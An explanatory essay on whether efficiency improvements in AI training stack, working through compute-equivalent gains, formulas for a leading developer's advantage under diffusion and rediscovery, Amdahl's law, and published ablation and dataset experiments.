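# Whether improvements in computing efficiency stack, and how large a lead they give an AI developer

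## What it means for efficiency gains to stack

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers make progress partly by buying more computing power and partly by finding methods that use it more efficiently. Better methods come as a series of separate improvements, such as a change to the network's design, cleaner training text, or faster code. Improvements stack when each one keeps its full value after a developer has adopted the others. Forecasts of competition between AI developers depend on whether this happens, because a company that finds many improvements before its rivals gains far more from them if they stack than if they overlap.

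### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network reads text in short units called tokens, and a program adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. Researchers call the arithmetic this takes "compute". They commonly estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. More compute generally produces a better model, and the improvement follows fairly regular curves known as scaling laws.

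Suppose a developer finds a training method that reaches the same quality with 0.6 × 10²⁰ operations instead of 1.2 × 10²⁰. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, written 2×. If the developer still uses all 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, it gets a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations under the old method. That larger number is the developer's effective compute, which is its physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently it uses that power, relative to a fixed starting method. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defined the term the same way in a February 2026 guide to the subject.

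Developers tend to reinvest the savings from efficiency gains. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a 2× "compute multiplier", his name for the same quantity, lets a developer get for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. He added that companies put such savings entirely into smarter models.

The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which sought a common unit for improvements measured on different tests. The method compares the scores of two models trained with the same amount of computation, one with the improvement and one without. The gain is the factor by which the old method's computation would have to grow to match the higher score. The example above instead measured how much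 less computation the new method needs to match the old one. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two measures can differ if an improvement helps more at some sizes of training run than at others.

The fixed starting method works like the base year for inflation-adjusted dollars, a comparison OpenAI drew in its 2020 analysis *AI and Efficiency*. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculated the apparent progress of one series of increasingly large models against two baselines. Efficiency grew by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, a network design that was standard before 2017, but did not grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM.

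### Two meanings of "additive"

Improvements are independent when the gain from each is the same whether or not the others are in use. Independent improvements stack, so their joint gain is the product of the separate gains:

joint gain = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ

People often call such gains "additive" because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₙ. But "additive" can also mean that the percentages add. For two 10% gains, the difference is small. Adding the percentages gives 20%, while adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the gains, which gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, or 21%. The extra percentage point comes from applying the second improvement to the gain from the first.

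With fifty improvements there are 1,225 pairs, each contributing an extra point of this sort, and then all the triples and larger groups. The results part company:

| Number of 10% gains | Percentages add | Logarithms add (full stacking) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20× | 1.21× |
| 10 | 2.0× | 2.6× |
| 20 | 3.0× | 6.7× |
| 50 | 6.0× | 117× |

Adding percentages therefore implies that later improvements give much smaller relative gains. The fiftieth improvement raises the total only from 5.9× to 6.0×, which is 1.7% better than the system just before it. So a claim that gains are "additive" may mean that they stack fully or that they fall far short of doing so.

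The combined gain from two improvements can be smaller or larger than the product of their separate gains. Imagine two filters for training text, each of which cuts the necessary computation by 20%, a gain of 1.25×. Together they may give 1.56× if they remove different junk, but they give only 1.25× if they remove the same junk, because the second filter then adds nothing. In other cases, a change that speeds up training but makes it unstable may be useless until another change restores stability, and the two together then exceed the product of their separate gains. The value of an improvement also depends on the model's design. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of Adam, a popular procedure for adjusting parameters, which makes transformers more efficient, although most of the best LSTMs used other procedures.

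### Where the assumption comes from

Researchers who study algorithmic progress have usually multiplied efficiency gains together. OpenAI stated in 2020 that hardware gains and algorithmic gains "are multiplicative". Its main example was a 2019 network that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with 44 times less training computation. OpenAI compared the two networks directly, so the 44× figure doesn't depend on how gains stack. Multiplying it by the growth in hardware assumes only that the newer method works equally well with more computing power. Multiplying the gains from two different methods requires a stronger assumption, because both methods can easily work on the same weakness.

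In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They modeled progress as a smooth exponential that multiplies the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data, rather than measuring improvements one by one. The growth rates of the two add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. The researchers were wary of the extrapolation because they had seen no 22,000-fold gain in their data.

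Stacking matters when they estimate how much of that total came from one invention. They estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2× and divided log 7 by log 20,000 to credit it with about 20% of nine years of algorithmic progress. Such shares make sense only if the logarithms of the separate gains add up to the logarithm of the total gain.

Davidson and colleagues also multiplied gains, though only once and with misgivings. They studied improvements that developers apply after the main training run. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that human raters preferred for following instructions, training on human demonstrations improved the model more than a 30-fold increase in computation, and further training on human ratings improved it more than another 130-fold increase. They therefore reported a combined gain above 3,900×. Because the ratings stage started from a model already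 trained on the demonstrations, multiplying the gains requires the 30× to hold at 130 times the computation, but doesn't require the two improvements to be independent. In their general discussion, they called the product of individual gains what one "might naively expect", suspected that the true joint gain was much lower, and said they lacked the data to find out.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute to both of these works the conventional view that efficiency gains multiply, so that a 2× and a 3× improvement make 6×. This describes the arithmetic fairly but is a little hard on Davidson and colleagues, who doubted the assumption themselves. In Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments, joint gains were smaller than the products. Yet to estimate a total for small training runs, they multiplied a measured 7.9× by published estimates of about 2×, 3× and 1.6× for improvements they had not tested,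 which gave 75.8×. Researchers still multiply gains largely because joint measurements are scarce and multiplying is the obvious substitute.

### Overlap, scarcity and copying

Debates about AI progress often treat three questions as one: whether each improvement's effect is independent of the others, whether improvements get harder to find, and whether rivals find or copy them. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

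A developer might find fifty 2% improvements in one year and twenty-five in the next. Even if they all stack perfectly, its efficiency grows 2.7× in the first year and only 1.6× in the second, because it found fewer improvements. Another developer might keep finding fifty a year and see the same slowdown because the new ones overlap with the old.

Forecasters commonly summarize how hard discoveries are to make with a number called the returns to research effort. Anson Ho explains for Epoch AI that returns of 1 mean that doubling all the research effort spent so far doubles efficiency, and returns of 2 mean that it quadruples it. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. Either scarcity or overlap would produce a low estimate, so the cause cannot be inferred from the estimate alone.

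Even an improvement that stacks fully with all others adds nothing to a company's lead once every competitor uses it. Competitors can copy the improvement or achieve similar gains through their own discoveries. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model cheaply, Amodei expected American companies to reach similar costs soon, mainly through their own discoveries along the usual trend. He also expected DeepSeek's methods to spread to both American and Chinese laboratories.

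### Growth advantage and lead

The global trend is the growth rate of effective compute across the rest of the field. A leader's growth advantage is its own growth rate minus the global trend. Both rates are expressed as logarithms because growth compounds from year to year. The leader's lead is the ratio of its effective compute to that of its rivals.

If the rest of the field multiplies its effective compute by 10 each year and the leader multiplies its own by 12.5, the leader's growth advantage is log 12.5 minus log 10. Starting from parity, its lead would be 1.25× after a year. A lead can also be measured as the time the field would need to reach the leader's current level at its usual pace. At 10× a year, that is about 1.2 months.

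How much time an efficiency lead represents depends on how fast efficiency improves, which nobody knows well. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is that training efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×. If efficiency were the only thing growing, a 1.25× lead would equal nearly four months of progress at 2× a year and about three weeks at 50×.

### Why AI-assisted research raises the stakes

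Many improvements are small. Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes one of about 2× and very occasionally one of about 10×. He guessed that all of these together came to perhaps 4× a year. Reaching 4× would take eight improvements of 1.2× if they stacked, but fifteen if their percentages only added.

AI systems may find small improvements much faster than people. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an experiment with an AI agent, a program that writes and runs code on its own. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days on the training of a small language model and found 20 improvements. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they sped up training by 11%, or about half a percent each if they contributed equally. Karpathy predicted that all the leading laboratories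 would do the same with swarms of agents, tuning small models and applying the best ideas to larger ones. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, lists his experiment alongside AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, two AI systems that sped up the low-level programs running on AI chips.

A developer with hundreds of half-percent improvements cannot test every combination of them. Just twenty can be combined in more than a million ways, and a half-percent effect is easy to lose in the random variation between training runs. As the number of improvements grows, it becomes more tempting to multiply the gains together, and the error from doing so wrongly gets larger. If an agent produced another 11% every two days for a year, full stacking would multiply efficiency by about 180 million, while adding the percentages would give 21×. The larger figure is not a credible forecast.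 It would be too high if later rounds found less, if new improvements overlapped with old ones, or if gains on small models shrank on large ones.

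## How stacking sets the size of a leader's advantage

A leading developer's advantage depends on how many improvements it finds that its rivals lack, how much each one raises efficiency on its own, and how much of that gain remains when the improvements are combined.

### The growth-advantage formula

Let g be the global trend in effective compute. A field that multiplies its effective compute by 4 each year has g = ln 4, or about 1.39, where ln is the natural logarithm. The leader buys computing power at the same pace as its rivals and uses all the same public methods. Without discoveries of its own, it would also grow at g, and the ratio of its effective compute to theirs would stay constant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same point about national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate,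 American output stays eight times as large.

Now let the leader find k private improvements a year, each with a compute-equivalent gain of m when tested alone. If the improvements stacked fully, a year's worth would add k × ln(m) to the logarithm of its efficiency. If they overlap, only a part of that survives. The surviving fraction is the retained share s, the logarithm of the joint gain divided by the logarithm of the product of the separate gains. The leader therefore grows at g + s × k × ln(m), and subtracting the field's rate leaves

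growth advantage = s × k × ln(m)

Starting from parity, the lead after t years is

lead = m^(s × k × t)

The field's growth rate g has dropped out of the formula, so the lead as a ratio is the same in a fast field and a slow one. The lead in months still differs between them.

The formula assumes that the retained share, s, stays constant as improvements accumulate. If s changes, the lead depends on its average over all the improvements so far, while the growth advantage at any moment depends on how much the newest ones add. The retained share must also account for overlap with public methods. For example, a private filter for training text gives the leader no advantage once the whole field trains on text that is already clean.

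### Twelve improvements a year

Take a leader that finds 12 improvements a year, each worth 1.05×, and keeps them all private for three years. It ends up with 36. How far ahead they put it depends on how they combine:

| How the 36 gains combine | Lead after three years | Months of a 4×-a-year trend |
|---|---|---|
| Full stacking (s = 1) | 5.8× | 15 |
| Partial stacking (s = 0.7) | 3.4× | 11 |
| Percentages add | 2.8× | 9 |
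| Complete overlap | 1.05× | under 1 |

With full stacking, the growth advantage is 12 × ln(1.05), or about 0.59, so the lead grows 1.8× a year. With s = 0.7, the growth advantage is 0.41 and the lead grows 1.5× a year. Because s is in the exponent, imperfect stacking reduces the lead by more as improvements accumulate. After one month, with a single improvement, the lead is 1.05× with full stacking and about 1.03× with s = 0.7.

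When percentages add, no constant s describes the result, because the retained share falls from 0.80 at the end of the first year to 0.59 at the end of the third. The lead is 1.6× after one year, 2.2× after two and 2.8× after three. Measured in months of trend, the first year adds about four months to the lead, the second just under three and the third about two. The lead keeps growing, but the leader's growth advantage shrinks toward zero.

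After three years, the lead would be 2.8× if percentages add and 3.4× if the leader retains 70% of the logarithm (s = 0.7), so three years of data would barely separate the two cases. After ten years the difference would be plain, with leads of 7× and 60×. A forecaster extrapolating from a short period therefore needs to know whether the retained share is steady or falling.

The last column comes from dividing logarithms:

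months of lead = 12 × ln(lead) / ln(yearly growth factor of the field)

A trend of 4× a year is only an illustration, and probably a slow one, because it roughly matches the growth of physical computation alone. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of 4.1× a year for notable models, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates 5× a year since 2020 for leading language models. Efficiency gains multiply this growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of these gains, including 3× a year for the main training run and Ho's 10× a year for all stages of training together. Multiplying each by 5× gives total growth of 15× or 50× a year. At those rates, the fully stacked lead of 5.8× would amount to about eight months or about five, compared with fifteen at 4× a year.

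### A six-month delay before rivals catch on

So far the leader has kept every improvement to itself. If rivals instead start using each one six months after the leader does, the leader still gains one private improvement a month for the first six months. In the seventh month it finds another, but rivals start using the first. From then on, the leader has six improvements that rivals lack.

The leader's advantage levels off at 1.05⁶, or 1.34×, which is about 2.5 months of progress at the trend of 4× a year. After three years, the leader has gained 5.8× from its 36 improvements, and its rivals have gained 4.3× from the first 30. Stacking speeds up both, so they now grow at the same rate of 4 × 1.8, or 7.2×, a year. At that rate, rivals would reach the leader's current level in 1.8 months.

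If D is the diffusion lag in years, the lead settles at m^(s × k × D), so stacking determines the size of a fixed lead. With s = 0.7, the lead levels off at 1.23×. If percentages add, the lead peaks at 1.3× after six months and then declines, because the six improvements that rivals lack are a shrinking part of the total. By the end of the third year, the leader is at 2.8× and its rivals are at 2.5×, so the lead is 1.12×.

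The economists Nelson and Phelps (1966) modeled this pattern in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* to explain why better-educated farmers adopted new techniques sooner. In their first model, the technology in use equals the best available technology of w years earlier. Both grow at the same rate, and the gap between them is constant. The gap is wider when the best available technology improves faster, because it then improves more in w years.

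The rivals in the example trail only in the leader's private improvements, so a six-month delay leaves them less than two months behind overall. If they also trailed by six months in chips and public methods, the lead would be 2.7×. Measured lags usually cover overall ability, so they combine lags in private improvements with lags in chips and public methods. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

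Nelson and Phelps thought a fixed delay unrealistic, since people have more reason to adopt new techniques when they would gain more from them. In their second model, followers close the gap faster when it is wider. As with a fixed delay, followers eventually grow as fast as the frontier. The gap settles at the frontier's growth rate divided by the rate at which followers catch up. If rivals close the gap in the leader's private improvements at a rate of 2 per year, which corresponds to an average delay of six months, the lead settles at 1.29× instead of 1.34×.

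A lead can still grow under a diffusion lag if the leader finds improvements at an increasing rate. Doubling the rate to 24 a year would raise the plateau from 1.34× to 1.80×. If improvements speed up later research, the rate might keep rising, and the lead would keep growing with it. A longer delay also raises the plateau. To sustain a 2× lead at 12 improvements a year, the leader would have to keep each one private for about 14 months.

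A few well-kept secrets can also matter more than the typical delay before an improvement leaks. Suppose 10 of each year's 12 improvements leak after six months and the other two never do. After three years, the leader has five recent improvements and six permanent secrets that its rivals lack, for a lead of 1.71×. The lead keeps growing by about 10% a year after that, because two more improvements stay secret each year.

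### When rivals make the same discoveries

Suppose a rival copies none of the leader's improvements but independently finds half of them at about the same time. The leader then gains only six exclusive improvements a year. With full stacking, its lead after three years is 1.05¹⁸, or 2.4×, instead of 5.8×. If the rival also obtains the other half after six months, the leader has only three exclusive improvements at any time, and its lead levels off at 1.16×.

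The rival may also find improvements that the leader misses. The formula then uses the difference between the number that only the leader finds and the number that only the rival finds. If the leader finds six such improvements a year and the rival finds two, the leader gains ground as if it had found four and the rival none. A leader that finds more improvements than anyone else can therefore have a small growth advantage, or none if its rivals find as many that it lacks.

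The number of rivals also matters. If five rivals each have a one-in-five chance of finding any given improvement, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The leader has almost ten exclusive improvements a year over any single rival if the rivals share nothing, but only about four if they publish their results or hire one another's researchers.

These chances depend partly on what the leader does. Forethought considers copying one of the more convincing objections to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, and notes that a copier may need very little information. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, it published a graph of performance against the computation spent on thinking. In Forethought's view, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A rival that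 knows a method works can skip many ideas that would have failed.

When improvements overlap, a rival that rediscovers only some of them erodes more of the leader's advantage. If two filters for training text remove the same junk, a leader with both has no lead over a rival with only one. The effect is smaller if the improvements' percentages add rather than compound. The leader's 36 improvements then give 2.8× and the rival's 18 give 1.9×, so the lead is 1.47×, far below the 2.4× of full stacking. Low stacking reduces what the leader gains from its later discoveries and lets rivals get most of the benefit with fewer discoveries.

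### Amdahl's law

Some improvements fail to multiply for a simple mechanical reason: speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part takes. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, used the argument against relying on machines with many processors, since some of the work has to run in sequence however many there are. If one part takes a share p of the time and becomes f times faster, then

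overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/f)

Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, and the chips spend 60 of them on arithmetic and 40 moving data. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic saves 30 hours, which makes the whole run 1.43× faster (100/70). A second method that also doubles the speed of the arithmetic would give the same 1.43× on its own, but it saves only 15 hours when added to the first. The joint gain is 1.82× (100/55), while the product of the separate gains is 2.04×. The retained share, which is the logarithm of the joint gain divided by the logarithm of that product, is therefore 0.84. A third doubling lowers it to 0.70. Such methods can never make the run more than 2.5× faster, because moving data still takes 40 hours.

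In the running example, suppose all 36 improvements speed up the same half of the training run. Each still gives 1.05× when tested alone, so it cuts the time for that half by about 9.5%. The leader's gain is then 1.54× after one year, 1.83× after two and 1.95× after three, just short of the 2× ceiling. Its lead is worth about six months of the 4× trend instead of fifteen, and a fourth year would add almost nothing.

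If the improvements are instead split evenly between the two halves, the joint gain is 6.1×, slightly more than the 5.8× of full stacking. Speeding up one half leaves the other with a larger share of the remaining time, so the next improvement to that other half saves a larger fraction of that time. Amdahl's law therefore makes gains fall short of their product only when they are concentrated in one part of the job. People also overestimate the total gain when they multiply the speedups of parts as if they were speedups of the whole. For example, doubling the speed of both the arithmetic and the data movement makes the run 2× faster, not 4×.

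Cunningham and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI systems that improve AI. In their example, training depends on two processes whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If AI systems improve only the second process, its share of the cost shrinks toward zero, and further progress on it stops mattering. The result is what they call a growth spurt, which stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first process. Individual components can have ceilings too. If the low-level programs that run on AI chips already use half of a chip's capacity, improving them can at most double efficiency.

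Improvements found by AI could plausibly bunch together. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new networks, where results are harder to check. They base this on first principles and ask for data on which kinds of algorithm benefit.

Amdahl's law does not limit many improvements, because they reduce a factor in a product rather than one term in a sum. The time for a training run is the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. If a filter cuts the number of tokens by a fifth and a program cuts the time per token by a fifth, the run takes 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the original time. This is a gain of 1.56×, the full product of the two separate 1.25× gains. But the time per token is a sum of the time spent on arithmetic, moving data and waiting, so improvements to only one of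 these run into a limit.

Forecasters disagree about which of these patterns describes AI research itself. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, assumed that AI would eventually speed up AI research by as much as 2,000×. Its forecasters argued that one slow activity need not limit overall progress. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster, an AI that chooses much better experiments could still more than double the pace of progress. This argument treats the quality of experiments and the speed of running them as factors that multiply.

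*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay, replied that research includes many other activities, such as cleaning data and designing tests, and that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each. If activities that take up 1% of the work get no faster, and nothing else compensates for them, the overall speedup cannot exceed 100×. A follow-up by the same author, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, conceded that the essay had misread parts of the forecast, especially what it meant by a "superhuman AI researcher", but still found such high speedups hard to accept. The forecasters' example shows that better choices can make up for a slow step, but it is much weaker support for speedups in the thousands, because at that scale something has to make up for every slow step.

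### Telling fewer discoveries from poorer stacking

Suppose the leader's private improvements raise its efficiency 1.8× in one year and only 1.5× in the next. The leader may have found fewer improvements, with k falling from 12 to 8.4 while s stayed at 1, or it may have found 12 again while s fell to 0.7. Both cases give the same growth rate because s and k enter the formula only as a product, which is 8.4 either way. A fall in the size of the typical improvement, from 1.05× to 1.035×, would produce the same slowdown.

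Most estimates of the returns to research start from such totals. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is exact only when efficiency grows at a constant rate. They assume that both roughly triple each year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3, or returns of 1. They most want AI companies to provide the growth rate of efficiency, the breakdown of research spending, and direct measures of how much AI contributes to research. These data would make the estimate more accurate, but they would not separate k from s.

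If a developer is finding fewer improvements, it can put more researchers or AI agents on the search. If its improvements all address the same weakness, it has to work on a different part of the system, because more searching in the same place will mostly turn up more overlap. The two problems also affect its lead differently, since scarcity hinders rivals who search for the same things, whereas overlap lets them get most of the benefit from a few discoveries.

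To tell the two apart, a developer can keep its original training method as a fixed reference, test each new improvement alone against it, and then test all of them together. For 12 improvements this takes 14 training runs: one for the reference, 12 for the separate tests and one for the combination. Testing every possible combination would take 4,096. The separate tests show the number and size of the improvements, and comparing the product of their gains with the joint gain gives s. If discoveries have become scarcer, the developer will find eight or nine improvements whose joint gain matches the product of their separate gains. If stacking has become poorer, it will find 12 whose separate gains multiply to 1.8× but whose joint gain is 1.5×. Gundlach and colleagues found their shortfall by running both kinds of test on historical improvements.

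Laboratory records can make poor stacking look like a shortage of good ideas. Developers usually test a new idea on their current system, because that is the system they want to improve. If the idea overlaps with an earlier improvement, it shows little or no gain there, so they discard it and record a failure. To correct for this, the developer would have to retest rejected ideas on the original method. But an idea that works only in the presence of an earlier improvement will show no gain on the original method, so the separate tests would miss it and the retained share could come out above 1.

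Small gains are also hard to measure accurately. Every separate test uses the same reference run, so an error in that run affects every comparison. If the reference happened to perform 1% worse than usual, each 1.05× gain would look like 1.06×. With twelve improvements, this error would count 12 times in the product of the separate gains but only once in the joint gain, so improvements that stacked perfectly would appear to have a retained share of 0.84. Repeating the reference run several times reduces the error, but gains of half a percent each would require many more repetitions.

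## Experiments that combine several improvements

A study of the transformer by Gundlach and colleagues is the most direct attempt so far to measure a retained share. In it, the joint gain fell far short of the product of the separate gains. This is weaker evidence against full stacking than it looks, because much of the shortfall depends on how they measured the gains, and the rest may mean that the improvements help one another.

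### Turning a modern transformer into an old one

Developers have changed many parts of the transformer since it was introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts components, on a small modern transformer. They restored the older versions of four parts. Three were the function that each layer applies to its intermediate results, the method for tracking word order, and normalization, which rescales numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range. The fourth was the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

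They first reverted the parts one at a time, in a model with 3.6 million parameters, and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same prediction error. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from normalizing before each layer's main operation instead of after it. The modern treatment of word order gave 1.44×, the modern function 1.17× and a newer normalization formula 1.09×, while the learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%. They calculated that the separate gains multiply to 3.55×. But when they reverted all four parts at once, the modern transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the old one, a retained share of 0.23.

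In the same comparison over a longer period, starting from the LSTM, the separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured joint gain was 7.9×, for a retained share of 0.67. This result does not independently confirm the one from the shorter comparison. Both figures include the step from the LSTM to the 2017-style transformer, worth about 6×, and dividing it out leaves roughly the same 3.55× and 1.33× as in the shorter comparison. The retained share is higher over the longer period only because the same shortfall is a smaller part of a larger total.

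Gundlach and colleagues got the 1.33× and 7.9× figures from curves they fitted to training runs of many sizes. In a footnote, they report that comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7× and 5.9×.

| Comparison | How they measured the joint gain | Product of separate gains | Joint gain | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four transformer changes | Fitted curves | 3.55× | 1.33× | 0.23 |
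| Four transformer changes | Individual runs | 3.55× | 2.7× | 0.78 |
| LSTM to modern transformer | Fitted curves | 21.7× | 7.9× | 0.67 |
| LSTM to modern transformer | Individual runs | 7.8× | 5.9× | 0.87 |

The product in the last row is lower because, in the individual runs, the gain from the LSTM to the old transformer was only about 2.2× (5.9/2.7). Multiplying that by 3.55 gives 7.8×.

The 2.7× is the fairer comparison with 3.55×, because the separate gains also came from individual runs. The 1.33× also relies on extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to runs of at least 10¹⁶ operations, but their transformers reach the chosen level of error at about 10¹⁵. The best estimate from this study is therefore a retained share of about 0.78, though it rests on only a handful of runs.

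Even the 3.55× depends partly on the assumption that the experiment was supposed to test. The old transformer normalized after each operation and used the older formula. Gundlach and colleagues tested those two differences separately but not together. Their published figures reach 3.55× only if the product includes both the 1.87× and the 1.09×, and including both assumes that the two multiply.

The models were also very weak. At the chosen level of error, a model is about as unsure of the next token as if 200 tokens were equally likely. Improvements might combine differently in a model that has learned much more.

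### Adding a part and removing a part

Gundlach and colleagues describe the improvements as "sub-multiplicative". This is right as a warning about ablation estimates, since multiplying them will probably overstate the joint gain. But it doesn't follow that the improvements overlap. An ablation measures what a finished system loses without one part. Whether improvements overlap depends on what each part adds to a system that lacks the others, which Gundlach and colleagues did not measure.

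Suppose an old system can adopt two changes, A and B. Adding A alone gives a gain of a, adding B alone gives b, and adding both gives c. If researchers start from the finished system and remove A, they are left with B, and efficiency falls from c to b. The ablation therefore credits A with a gain of c/b. In the same way, removing B credits it with c/a. The product of the two estimates is

(c/b) × (c/a) = c²/(ab)

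The product of the ablation estimates is larger than the true joint gain, c, exactly when c is larger than ab, the product of the gains from adding each change alone. So if the joint gain falls short of the product of the ablation estimates, each change yields a larger gain when the other is present.

| | Gains from adding each alone | Product | Joint gain | Gains estimated by removing each | Product |
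|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 1.25× and 1.25× | 1.56× | 1.25× | 1× and 1× | 1× |
| Independence | 1.2× and 1.5× | 1.8× | 1.8× | 1.2× and 1.5× | 1.8× |
| Mutual help | 1.2× and 1.5× | 1.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× and 2× | 3.2× |

The top row shows two filters that remove the same junk. Taking either one away changes nothing, so ablations make both look worthless. Overlap therefore makes ablation estimates too small, the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found, which was estimates that were too large. In the bottom row, the same system has a retained share of 0.75 if researchers calculate it from ablations and 1.49 if they calculate it from additions.

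Gundlach and colleagues also explain their results by suggesting that the improvements help each other. They compare an ablation to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run far worse than in the Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Swapping any single part would then appear to make the car much worse, while swapping all of them would produce a working old car. This pattern occurs when parts depend on each other, not when they are redundant.

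The inference is weaker with more than two changes. Suppose each of three changes gives 1.5× alone, any two give 1.6×, and all three give 2.2×. Removing one change takes the system from 2.2× to 1.6×, so the ablation estimate for each change is 1.375×, and the product of the three estimates is 2.6×. The joint gain of 2.2× is less than that product, as in Gundlach and colleagues' study, but it is also less than 3.4×, the product of the gains from adding each change alone. Any two of these changes overlap heavily, but the third adds a good deal once the other two are in place.

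Such cases require three or more changes to interact in a way that no pair does. If changes interact only in pairs, a combined gain smaller than the ablation estimates predict still means that the changes help each other more than they overlap across the whole set, though some pairs may overlap. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts, so their data cannot rule out overlap within some pairs or interactions among three or more parts.

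The same formula gives another reason to distrust the 1.33×. If the four changes behaved like two, c²/(ab) would be 3.55. With c at 1.33, ab would then be only 0.5, so the effects of adding the changes separately to the old transformer would multiply to halve its efficiency. With a joint gain of 2.7×, ab would be about 2, which is much more believable.

Incomplete tuning could also explain part of the shortfall. Developers choose many settings to suit the full system, and those settings may no longer suit it once a part is removed. Gundlach and colleagues tried several learning rates for each ablation but did not retune every other setting. Any loss from poor settings makes the missing part look more valuable than it was, and the error multiplies across the four estimates. To find out how the changes interact, they would need only four more small experiments, each adding one of the changes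 to the old transformer on its own.

Until then, a forecaster should avoid mixing the two kinds of measurement. A retained share of 0.78 is a reasonable discount for gains estimated by ablation. Gains measured by adding one change to an old system may need no discount, and could even understate the total.

Improvements that strengthen each other would also make a lead harder to copy piece by piece. In the bottom row of the table, a rival that copies only A gets a 1.2× gain and remains 2× behind a leader with both changes. Copying only B leaves it 1.6× behind. If the changes were independent and had equal gains, with the same joint gain of 2.4×, copying either one would leave the rival only about 1.55× behind. A rival that has all the changes no longer faces this obstacle.

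### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

Gundlach and colleagues did not test training text, which may matter more than the network's design. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Jerry Han compared the two directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one published model recipe, which covers the network's design and the training procedure. The recipes run from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Ultra-FineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to pick out useful text.

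They trained one model with each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset, using about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per run. Prediction error is hard to compare between models that learned from different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They also ran some combinations at several sizes, up to 10¹⁹ operations, and used the resulting curves to convert scores into compute-equivalent gains. Over the six years, the gain was 12× from better data and 3.7× from better recipes.

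Patel and Han concluded that improvements in recipes and in data are mostly independent. A model that gives each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points, then adds the two, explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The improvements look less independent when measured in compute. Recipes improved efficiency by 1.24× a year and data by 1.51× a year, which multiply to 1.87×, but the gain was only 1.57× a year when both improved together. Over six years, these combined rates compound to 43× and 15×, and the retained share is 0.72.

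The two findings are compatible, because an additive model can explain most of the variance even when gains fall well short of adding up. Suppose a new recipe raises a score by 4 points, a new dataset raises it by 8, and the two together raise it by 9, a quarter less than the expected 12. The best additive model still explains 96% of the variance across the four combinations, mostly because the dataset has by far the largest effect. Patel and Han's datasets also differed greatly in quality, so an additive model was likely to explain a high percentage of the variance whether or not the gains fully stacked.

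The other 12% of the variance includes any interaction between recipes and datasets, as well as random variation between training runs. With only one run per combination, nobody can tell how much comes from each.

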